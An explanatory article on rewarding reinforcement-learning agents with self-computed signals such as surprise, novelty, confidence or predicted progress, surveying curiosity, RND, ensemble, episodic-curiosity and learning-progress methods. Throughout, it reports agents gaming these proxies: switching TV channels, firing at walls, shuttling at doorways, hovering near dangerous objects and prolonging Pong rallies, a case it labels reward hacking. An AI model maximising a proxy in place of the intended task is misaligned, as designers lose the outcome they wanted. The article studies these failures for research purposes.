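# Rewarding an agent for its own uncertainty or confidence instead of verified success, with cases from learned navigation

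## Two kinds of reward: reaching the goal and satisfying one's own model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program moving through a simulation, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most of a numerical signal called the reward. The designer can have the reward come from outside the agent, as when a simulator registers that a robot has reached its destination. The designer can also have it calculated from the agent's own models, using measures such as how badly the agent predicted the last camera image, how sure it is of its position, or how close to success it estimates it is. An internal reward is useful mainly because it is available at every step, whereas a robot that has learned nothing yet may never reach the destination, but an agent can often collect an internal reward without doing the task.

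### A robot in a maze

Suppose a wheeled robot has to find the exit of a maze. At each time step, it is in a *state*, here its position and heading. It chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning fifteen degrees, then enters a new state and receives a reward r, which may be zero. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and it learns by changing that policy. An *episode* is one attempt, from the entrance to the exit or until a time limit.

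The robot's objective is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, a robot that gets out on its tenth step has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and one that needs twenty steps has a return of about 0.14. Without discounting, both would have a return of 1, and the reward would not favour the shorter route.

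The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the robot's current policy. The robot learns a *value estimate*, V(s), usually by applying the consistency rule that a state's value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. A reward at the exit therefore raises the estimate for the square next to the exit, then for the square before that, and so on back towards the entrance. The estimate is still a prediction, and it can be badly wrong in corridors the robot has seldom visited.

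The two ways of rewarding this robot look like this:

- **Verified success:** r = 1 if the simulator confirms arrival, and 0 otherwise
- **Self-computed reward:** r = f(the agent's own model at this state)

Verified success means that something outside the agent's models has checked that the task is complete. The function f can be almost anything the agent can calculate about its own predictions, uncertainty, confidence or value estimates. Researchers call a reward that the agent generates itself, usually to encourage exploration, an *intrinsic reward*, and one from the environment an *extrinsic reward*. A *proxy* is a quantity optimised in place of the real goal.

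### Why arrival alone is often too rare

The 0-or-1 reward requires no domain knowledge beyond the task specification, an advantage that *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) points out. But an untrained policy acts more or less at random, and every episode has a return of zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, no action looks better than any other, so the learning algorithm has no basis for adjusting the policy.

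In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested whether adding a reward for surprise would help agents reach a goal in a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by fifteen degrees, or stand still. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those also rewarded for surprise typically learned to reach it every time.

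Random search quickly becomes impractical as the required sequence of actions gets longer. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a test called deep sea, an N-by-N grid in which only one sequence of N two-way choices leads to the reward. Random actions find it with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. According to *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), this takes about a million episodes on average for N = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. At a thousand episodes per second, the larger grid would take about thirty thousand years. The usual remedy, adding occasional random moves to an otherwise greedy policy, does not help much. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that these moves are chosen without regard to the agent's uncertainty, so the agent keeps retrying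 actions that have already proved poor.

Most designers therefore keep the task reward and add an intrinsic one to it:

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × intrinsic reward

where the weight η is often small. The hope is that the bonus leads the agent through the maze until it stumbles on the exit, after which the real reward takes over. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the sum defines a different problem from the original one, and that a bonus which persists can pull the trained policy away from the best solution. The effect does not need a large bonus. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every step forever has a return of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. Leaving the maze ends the episode and brings at most 1. A robot that maximises the sum will stay inside, even if it is standing next to the exit.

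### Rewards for uncertainty, for certainty and for apparent progress

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify intrinsic rewards. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several competing schemes, including one that separates surprise, novelty and skill learning and another that separates knowledge from competence. To predict what an agent will do when it maximises such a reward, it is more useful to know what increases the reward than to classify it.

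Among methods that reward an agent according to its own model, the largest group rewards uncertainty. To encourage exploration, these methods give a high reward where the model predicts badly or has little experience. The simplest version counts visits and gives a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state.

Other designs reward certainty, which pushes behaviour the opposite way. For example, a robot can earn reward for being certain of its location. In language models, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method whose sole reward is the model's confidence in its own output, and reported that it matched training on verified answers in mathematics. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether such gains last under continued training.

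A third group rewards the agent for reaching states that its own value estimate, or its own model of success, rates highly. Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, give a clean example. They trained a model on recorded robot demonstrations to predict d(o, g), the number of steps that remain between an observation o and a goal g. The robot then practised on its own, with the predicted progress as its reward:

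r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

Where there was no outside detector, as in the real-world experiments, the same model also served as the success detector, and the task counted as complete once d fell below a small threshold. −d is itself a value estimate, the demonstrator's predicted return under a reward of −1 for every step before the goal.

In a small navigation test, the demonstrations wandered through five waypoints before heading for the target, and a policy trained only to imitate them copied the detours. Practice on the self-computed reward brought the paths close to optimal. On a table-top manipulation task, 10% more robot time spent in practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. Two precautions probably helped. The researchers froze the copy of the model that computed the reward, so that training the policy could not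 change how the reward was computed, and a human operator could end an episode. The frozen model's reward can still be wrong in situations that the demonstrations never covered.

Some rewards don't fit these groups. *Empowerment*, for instance, rewards an agent for being in states where its actions strongly influence what it will observe next, which is neither uncertainty nor progress.

### A coin and an unexplored room

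The effect of a reward based on uncertainty depends largely on which kind of uncertainty it measures. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard distinction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, even after watching a thousand more. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A robot that has never entered a room cannot predict what its camera will show there, but one visit removes most of that uncertainty.

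Uncertainty that more data can reduce often occurs together with randomness that remains. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin. Repeated tosses will reveal its bias, but the outcome of each toss stays random. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input feature can make apparently random outcomes predictable. For example, a door that opens on a timer seems to open at random to a robot without a clock.

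An exploring robot should go to the room and ignore the coin, but the three usual measures of uncertainty differ in how well they distinguish the two.

**Prediction error.** The agent trains a model f to predict what follows from state s and action a. Its reward is the squared distance between the prediction and what actually happened:

r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state and φ(s′) is a compressed description of it, used because predicting raw pixels works poorly. Burda and colleagues used this reward in the nine-room maze. In the unexplored room, the error starts high and shrinks as the model learns. For the coin, if heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5. That prediction is off by 0.5 on every toss, so the reward stays at 0.25 however long the agent continues. Researchers call the resulting fixation the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows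 endless random images.

**Ensemble disagreement.** Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five models instead of one, each from a different random start and on a different random sample of the same experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where K is the number of models and f̄ their average prediction. Given enough tosses, all five models settle on 0.5 for the coin, and the reward disappears. For an unvisited room no data forces them to agree, so it stays high. The formula does not contain s′, which means that the agent can calculate the reward before it acts. Agreement is no proof of accuracy, however, since five models with the same blind spot will agree too.

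**Random network distillation (RND).** This method comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. It uses a target network g, which the designers fill with random weights and never change, and a predictor network h, which learns to copy the target's outputs on the observations that the agent has collected:

r = ‖h(s′) − g(s′)‖²

Random network distillation (RND) trains a predictor network to copy the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised target network, and rewards the agent for the predictor's error. The error measures novelty because the predictor copies the target well on familiar inputs and poorly on unfamiliar ones. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and failed optimisation.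 Only the first is a good reason to explore. RND avoids the second because the target always gives the same output for the same input, and it avoids the third if the predictor can represent the target. But an endless supply of new random images can still count as unfamiliar input. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received the RND bonus without any game reward consistently found more than half of the rooms.

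Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected RND error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. Real networks are finite, so the theorem helps explain why RND works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Designers often rescale such rewards during training, which can affect whether they fade. *InDRiVE* (2025), a simulated-driving system that implements all three measures, subtracts a running average from the raw signal and divides by a running standard deviation. The result measures how uncertain a state is compared with recent ones, so it need not approach zero when the raw uncertainty does.

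Better training does not fix a reward that favours an uninformative choice. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Play keeps the display active and answers button presses with random digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. Every policy that maximises the surprise reward chooses play, whatever the discount factor. So does every policy that maximises empowerment, or a particular count bonus over 64 steps or more. The paper proves these results for optimal policies, so a stronger learning algorithm would only make the agent choose play more reliably.

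### Comparing the cases

This kind of failure is known as Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that this wording is Strathern's, generalising Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers used them for control.

Numbers the agent computes itself can also enter the reward through *relabelling*, which means attaching new rewards or goals to experience the agent has already recorded.

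Experiments in this area differ widely, but four questions make them comparable: what the designers rewarded, what the agent did apart from how much reward it earned, whether the reward fades with experience or can be collected indefinitely, and what checked success. In the nine-room maze, the simulator checked success. In the real-world robot experiments of Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, the model that computed the reward also determined when the robot had finished.

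## A maze with a television: agents rewarded for surprise

A bonus for surprise, measured as prediction error, helped agents find the goal in the nine-room maze. Learning slowed drastically when Burda and colleagues added a television to the same maze. In other experiments, agents got stuck in much the same way on things nobody had intended as traps, including a gun and the boundary between two rooms of a video game.

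### What curiosity bought

All the agents in the nine-room maze learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents given only the goal reward never found the goal. One version of the curious agent predicted a fixed random network's description of the next image, while the other predicted the description from a network that kept learning during the run. Both versions learned the task.

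A year earlier, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) had reported a similar result in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the game Doom. The map also had nine rooms, and an agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest. When the shortest route to the vest took about 270 steps, the ordinary learner failed and the curious one learned quickly. At about 350 steps, the ordinary learner never succeeded, while the curious one achieved a perfect score in 66% of its runs. When the researchers replaced the curiosity signal with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so the benefit came from what the prediction errors measured rather than from extra reward alone.

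Agents can still need a bonus in newer simulators. In *JAXenstein*, a fast simulator for first-person mazes (Tao and Konidaris, 2026), PPO learned a small maze with one start and one goal only when it was given a bonus from either random network distillation (RND) or the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues. In a maze modelled on one from the simulator DeepMind Lab, all three versions did poorly, so a bonus is not always enough.

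Surprise can even replace the task reward. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari video games with surprise as the only reward, and the agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% to 75% of the games, depending on the features they used. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the player succeeds. Losing all lives restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to show players new things as they progress, so looking for novelty often coincides with playing well.

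Seeking surprise doesn't always raise an agent's score. In Pong, the curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. When the researchers made both players curious, the rallies became so long that the game emulator broke down and started cycling randomly through background colours.

### A television and a channel button

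Burda and colleagues had not noticed the noisy-TV problem in their games, so they built a test for it. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, but in some runs the agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

A small calculation shows how little a television has to pay. Suppose that an agent needs twenty steps to get to the goal and collects a reward of 1 on the next step, which ends the episode. The television pays a bonus of b at every step for as long as the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring any surprise along the way:

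value of the goal = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

value of the television = b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b / (1 − 0.99) = 100b

Watching the television is worth more than reaching the goal once the bonus per step, b, exceeds about 0.008, less than a hundredth of the goal reward. The threshold is lower for more distant goals. If the goal is 200 steps away, its discounted reward is about 0.13, and a bonus of 0.0014 per step adds up to more.

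Two changes to the set-up raise the break-even bonus. If the agent returns to the start after each success and can collect the goal reward repeatedly, the goal is worth about 4.3 and the break-even bonus rises to 0.043. If instead the bonus shrinks by 10% at every step, as it might when the agent is learning something, the television is worth only about 9.2b, so b must start above 0.089 for the television to be worth more than the goal. A fading bonus can therefore be roughly ten times as large as a persistent one before it draws the agent away from the goal.

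These figures apply only once the agent has learned what the goal is worth. Before its first success, its value estimate for the goal is close to zero, so any positive b exceeds it. At that stage, only surprise elsewhere in the maze can draw the agent away from the television, and that surprise fades as the agent learns the rooms. After the agent has found the goal a few times by chance, the 0.82 becomes part of the comparison and can outweigh the television's bonus if the bonus is small enough. This may be why the television slowed learning so much and yet some runs recovered, although Burda and colleagues did not test the explanation.

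### Why the curiosity module does not filter out the channel button

Pathak and colleagues designed their method, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), to deal with part of the problem of irrelevant randomness. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict the position of every leaf, and it doesn't need to. They distinguish among things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it cannot control that don't affect it (such as the leaves). A good curiosity reward should ignore only the third group.

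ICM tries to achieve this by choosing what the agent has to predict. It has three parts:

1. An encoder φ turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder learns its features by helping this model guess correctly.
3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ, and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).

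The reward is the forward model's error, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so their positions don't help predict its action. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to record them, and what the features leave out cannot cause a prediction error. To test this, the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's image with white noise that it could not influence. ICM still solved the task from 270 steps away, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

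The channel button makes this filter fail. If the picture on the television changes only when the agent presses the button, a changed picture is the best evidence of a press, and the inverse model needs that evidence. The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect a change only if different pictures have different features. The features must therefore carry some information about which picture is showing. The forward model has to predict this information but can't, because the next channel is random, so the prediction error stays high for as long as the agent keeps pressing.

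*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, likewise separate noise already present in the world from noise the agent triggers, and call exploration that is robust to either kind an open problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching television under ICM as reward hacking, or maximising the reward as written without achieving what the designers wanted.

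### Firing at walls in DeepMind Lab

The television was an artificial test, but Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) came across the same behaviour with a standard set of actions in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability*. They trained agents in DeepMind Lab (DMLab), a simulator of first-person mazes where an agent can move, turn and fire a gun. Each episode lasted two minutes and took place in a new maze with its own layout and wall textures. An agent that reached the goal received a reward of 10 and was moved to another random spot to look for the goal again.

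The researchers compared plain PPO, PPO with ICM, PPO with their own bonus (episodic curiosity) and PPO with a *coverage oracle*. The oracle divides the map into square cells and rewards the agent for the number of cells it visits in an episode. It uses the agent's true coordinates, which the other methods do not receive, so it is a reference point rather than a fair competitor. Every method had a budget of 20 million steps, and each result is an average over 30 training runs.

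In the original goal task, the agent and the goal sometimes started in the same room. The researchers made a "very sparse" version in which they never did. ICM scored slightly better there than plain PPO, 11.2 against 8.6, but the gap was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The researchers found that the ICM agents habitually fired until they ran out of ammunition. A shot changes the picture in a way that is hard to predict, and the agent can fire at any time while it has ammunition.

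The researchers then removed the goal reward, to see how the agents behaved before they had ever found a goal. They used the oracle's measure to score how much of the maze each agent covered:

| Agent | Score in the very sparse goal task | Coverage without task reward | Coverage without task reward or firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 8.6 | 191 | 217 |
| PPO with ICM | 11.2 | 72 | 87 |
| PPO with episodic curiosity | 24.7 | 475 | 492 |
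| PPO with coverage oracle | 54.3 | 796 | 795 |

Plain PPO had nothing to learn from in the coverage tests, so it moved more or less at random. ICM covered well under half as much of the maze as PPO did. Its coverage rose early in training and then declined, even though the agent kept learning from its bonus. Surprise was a fair measure of exploration for a short period, until further optimisation made it a poor one.

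Removing the gun, the most obvious distraction, did not restore exploration. ICM's coverage rose only from 72 to 87, while plain PPO reached 217. The researchers hypothesized from videos that the agents now stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the whole view.

Savinov and colleagues also tested a television. They covered a quarter of the agent's view with random pictures, which in some versions changed only when the agent used a special action and in another changed at every step. ICM scored below plain PPO in all five versions of both goal tasks. With noise that the agent could not control, ICM's score in the very sparse task fell from 11.2 to 6.0, while plain PPO's stayed almost the same, at 8.7. That result is hard to reconcile with the white-noise test that ICM had passed, but the mazes in this later test changed from episode to episode, which may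 have made the noise harder to filter out. Savinov and colleagues had an interest in showing that a rival method was weak, but they first checked that their copy of ICM reproduced its published ViZDoom results, and they tuned every method with the same procedure.

Their paper overstates one result by describing the agents in Burda and colleagues' television maze as learning to switch channels forever. Some of those agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

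### Rewarding places that take effort to reach

Episodic curiosity bases the reward on how many steps an observation is from anything the agent has already seen in the episode, rather than on whether the observation was predictable. Pressing a channel button may produce a surprising picture, but that picture is only one step from the previous one.

The agent first needs a way to estimate distance in steps from images alone. Savinov and colleagues trained a *reachability network* for this on pairs of images from the agent's own recordings. They labeled a pair "close" if the agent saw the two images within k steps of each other, with k usually 5, and "far" if many more steps lay between them. The network learned to output a number near 1 for close pairs and near 0 for far ones.

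The bonus then works as follows:

1. The agent starts each episode with an empty memory.
2. At every step, the reachability network compares the current observation with each one in memory.
3. The method combines these results into a single similarity score C between 0 and 1. The maximum would be the natural choice, but one mistaken comparison could then decide the score, so the researchers used the 90th percentile.
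4. The agent receives the bonus b = α(β − C). Here α sets the size of the bonus, and β was 0.5 in the maze experiments.
5. If the bonus is above a threshold, which the researchers set at zero, the observation goes into memory. When the memory is full, at 200 entries, the new observation replaces a random old one.
6. At the end of the episode, the agent clears the memory.

In DMLab, α was 0.03, so an observation with a similarity of 0.1 earned the agent 0.03 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.012, and one with a similarity of 0.9 lost it the same amount. An agent that stands still and fires loses reward if the network classifies the view after a shot as close to the view before it. The threshold in step 5 is necessary because if the agent stored every observation, the current one would always be within a step of the last, and the agent could never earn a bonus.

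Clearing the memory lets the agent earn the bonus again in every episode, so the bonus does not disappear during training. Within an episode, however, the agent has to keep finding places far from those in its memory. ICM rewarded gunshots without requiring the agent to reach new places.

Episodic curiosity outperformed ICM in every version of the television test, although its own scores also fell. The agent still computes this reward itself, and the reward depends on the reachability network being right. When Savinov and colleagues took a network trained on a single-room level with unchanging textures and used it in the mazes, coverage dropped to 43, compared with 191 for plain PPO, which has no bonus. In the very sparse goal task, the mismatched network lowered the score to 0.8. Retraining the network while the agent learned raised the score in that task from 24.7 to 40.5.

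Even the coverage oracle, which measures coverage without error, was an imperfect substitute for the task. In a level where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, the oracle agent scored 8.97 and plain PPO scored 9.41. In the videos, the oracle agent sometimes ran around too much and missed some of the good objects. The loss is small, but it comes from using coverage as a proxy, so measuring coverage more accurately would not remove it.

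### Skulls, doorways and random network distillation

RND does not have to predict the next image, so random changes in the world should distract it less. Burda and colleagues compared it with a forward-prediction bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, changing only what the predictor had to predict. The game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen, a standard way to stop agents memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The agents with the forward-prediction bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, one repeated action decides which room appears next, and the agent cannot know whether the repetition will happen.

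The doorway acted as a television and lowered the agents' scores. Agents with the forward-prediction bonus finished with an average of 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 8,152 for RND. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall!.

Once the RND agents had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers tentatively suggest that because such moments are hard to reach and survive, they are rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones, so the predictor is trained on them less and the bonus stays relatively high.

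This failure is milder than the one at the doorway, because it usually began only after the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get. It would be more serious in a robot. A novelty bonus of this kind can favour states that are rare because they are dangerous, and its formula includes no penalty for danger. A task reward may penalise danger indirectly, if a crash stops the agent from collecting more reward.

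RND should soon stop rewarding an agent for watching a television with a few fixed channels, since the predictor can learn every picture, but it keeps rewarding the agent if the images are always new. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that the agent got stuck this way when RND's input included the random pixels of a television. Giving RND only the agent's state prevented this, but the agent still spent much of its time in the random half of the environment, because RND does not measure whether there is anything there to learn.

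### A noisy room and a learner that aims at the goal

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how far noise distracts RND in a four-room maze. The agent started in one corner and the goal was in the opposite one. The researchers added a number to the agent's observation that changed randomly at every step in one of the rooms off to the side and stayed at zero everywhere else. The agent could not influence the number, and it had nothing to do with the goal.

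They compared PPO+RND, which received both a goal reward and a novelty bonus, to single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which receives no reward from the environment. SGCRL is *goal-conditioned*, meaning its policy takes the desired goal as an input. It learns to represent each state, and each pair of a state and an action, as a list of numbers, so that a pair's representation resembles those of the states that tend to follow. It then chooses actions that lead towards states whose representations resemble the goal's.

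Without the noise, RND reached the goal in 90% of attempts and SGCRL in 98%. The noisy room lowered these success rates by about 11% and 8% respectively. The methods differed much more in where they spent their time. RND spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as SGCRL did, and kept going back even after it had found the goal.

The researchers also divided the possible observations into cells, counting different values of the random number as different cells. RND visited 91% of them and SGCRL 36%. In the maze without noise, RND had visited 82% and SGCRL 90%, so SGCRL was capable of exploring well. High coverage was a sign of good exploration in Savinov and colleagues' mazes, but here most of the additional cells were just new values of a meaningless number.

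In a second test, the agent could control the extra number, but the number was still irrelevant to the goal. RND visited about 65% of the cells and SGCRL about 40%. A filter for randomness would not have helped RND, because the states were predictable. They were new, but visiting them did not help with the task.

Bastankhah and colleagues proved that SGCRL, which has no novelty bonus and does not rely on verified success, in effect maximises a reward that it computes itself: the similarity between its representations of the states it visits and of the goal. The proof relies on an assumption about how these representations align during training. Until the agent finds the goal, training lowers this similarity for places it has already visited, which pushes it on to new ones. The researchers also overwrote the representation of a patch of floor in one room to match the goal's. The agent then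 visited that room far more often, and it frequently made a detour to the patch even in episodes where it reached the real goal.

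## Rewarding learning instead of surprise: repairs and a test they can fail

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching a television that shows random pictures because it can never learn to predict them. Researchers have tried to fix this by rewarding the agent only for errors that learning can remove. This fix works only as well as the agent can estimate something it cannot observe directly, such as how random a step is or how much its model has improved.

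### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the agent's prediction network a second output. The first output predicts the next image. The second predicts a variance for each pixel, meaning the squared error that the network expects from randomness alone. The reward is the actual squared error minus this variance, averaged over the D pixels:

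r = (1/D) Σⱼ [(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − ησ̂ⱼ²]

Here sⱼ is the pixel's true value, ŝⱼ the prediction, σ̂ⱼ² the predicted variance and η a weight. For the fair coin, whose squared error stays at 0.25, a well-trained network also predicts a variance of 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

The network learns the variance from its own errors. For a single pixel, training minimises

(s − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

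A high variance reduces the penalty for errors but adds a penalty of its own. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, whether the errors come from randomness or from a model that hasn't learned yet. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the random part, and that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones an exploring agent most needs to judge.

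Their settings push the agent away from noise quite strongly. In the video games they set η to 2, so each toss of a correctly estimated coin gives the agent a reward of −0.25. In the grid worlds they set λ to 0.1, which by the formula above drives the predicted variance towards ten times the average squared error. They also replaced negative rewards with zero there.

The grid worlds had four or six rooms, and one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Without this noise, subtracting the variance made little difference to exploration. With it, an agent rewarded for prediction error alone visited far fewer states, while the agent that subtracted the variance explored almost as well as before. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. RND and ICM did better than the new method when the photographs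 were absent and worse when they were present.

The researchers also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent trained only on ICM's reward drove in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the new bank positions nor the explosions. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the game score rose even as the agent covered much less of the maze. Subtracting the variance made the agent explore more of the maze but score fewer points, so the game score was a misleading measure of exploration here.

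### Paying for improvement

Hou and colleagues do not estimate the noise at all. They reward the agent when its model gets better. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), updates the prediction model at intervals and trains a second network, the error model, to predict how large the errors were before the latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log(current error)

where g(o, a) is the error model's prediction of the earlier log error for observation o and action a. Because of the logarithms, the reward measures proportional improvement. Halving the error pays log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 8 to 4 or from 0.08 to 0.04. On random pictures a fully trained model makes the same average error before and after an update, so the reward averages zero.

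Hou and colleagues use an error model instead of having the agent keep a copy of the old prediction model and compare it with the new one on the latest picture. They prove that a comparison with one particular earlier model can come out negative even when the data were informative, so they use an expected error instead. They also prove that the resulting reward is at least a fixed multiple of the *information gain*, the amount by which new data change the agent's beliefs about its model's parameters, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

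The proof assumes Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere. It gives only a lower bound, which does not rule out a large reward where the information gain is small, so it does not establish the paper's claim that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of that gain.

The main test used a simulated three-dimensional maze of three rooms, with 2,176 states to visit and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In another, when the agent stood idle, a random photograph replaced its view. LPM visited the most states in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance in time from earlier observations came first, with 1,276.

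A second test used MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. When the researchers added an action that produced random observations, LPM's coverage of the possible positions and speeds fell from 76.5% to 67.0%. Ensemble disagreement covered more than LPM without noise (91.2%) but less with it (61.0%). The variance-subtracting method fell from 33.0% to 13.2%. Each was run only five times, and LPM's results under noise had a standard deviation of almost 15 points, so its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain, though its advantage over the variance-subtracting method is much clearer.

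Any reward for learning depends on the learner to stop changing when there is nothing left to learn. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a simple setting where the agent repeatedly chooses which of several noisy or drifting numbers to observe, and a separate learner estimates each one. Rewards for the amount of learning, such as the change in a learner's weights, produced useful behaviour if each learner slowed down when progress was impossible. A learner with a fixed step size doesn't slow down. If it already estimates a fair coin's chance of heads at 0.5 and adjusts by 0.1 times its error, the next toss moves the estimate by 0.05, and later tosses keep moving it. An agent rewarded for these changes would keep earning reward indefinitely from watching the coin.

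LPM measures errors rather than movement, so it avoids that problem. But its error model has to keep up with a prediction model that changes at every update. If it overestimates the earlier errors at the television, the agent receives reward for progress that never happened.

### Subtracting what the model will never learn

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a reward that would be too expensive to compute: how much each update improves the model's predictions for everything the agent has seen so far. Consider one observation, made at step 10. Its error changes with every later update, and the reward at that update includes the change. When all these changes are added up without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel, which leaves the error at step 10 minus the error at the end of training. The agent can therefore collect the same total by earning, at each step,

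r = e(s, a) − c(s, a)

where e is the current prediction error and c is the error that will remain once the model has finished learning. The agent cannot know c in advance, so a small network, the critic, estimates it. After each update the agent measures the model's new error on the same observation, and the critic learns to predict that number from the agent's position.

Older curiosity rewards are special cases of this formula. Setting c to zero gives plain surprise, and using the error measured after a single update gives the simplest form of learning progress.

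The test environment is a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which a model can learn. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, so the error on a random pattern cannot fall below √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The score is the model's average error on the learnable half, over five runs:

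| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Late training time spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic, as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, as a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
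| True noise level instead of a critic | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for plain prediction error ended with a model that had learned no more about the fixed patterns than about the random ones. Rewarding improvement after one update helped a great deal, but that agent still did worse than one that moved at random. This reward is very noisy because a single update can lower the error on a random picture by chance. The result is not a direct test of LPM, which replaces one of the two error measurements with a learned average.

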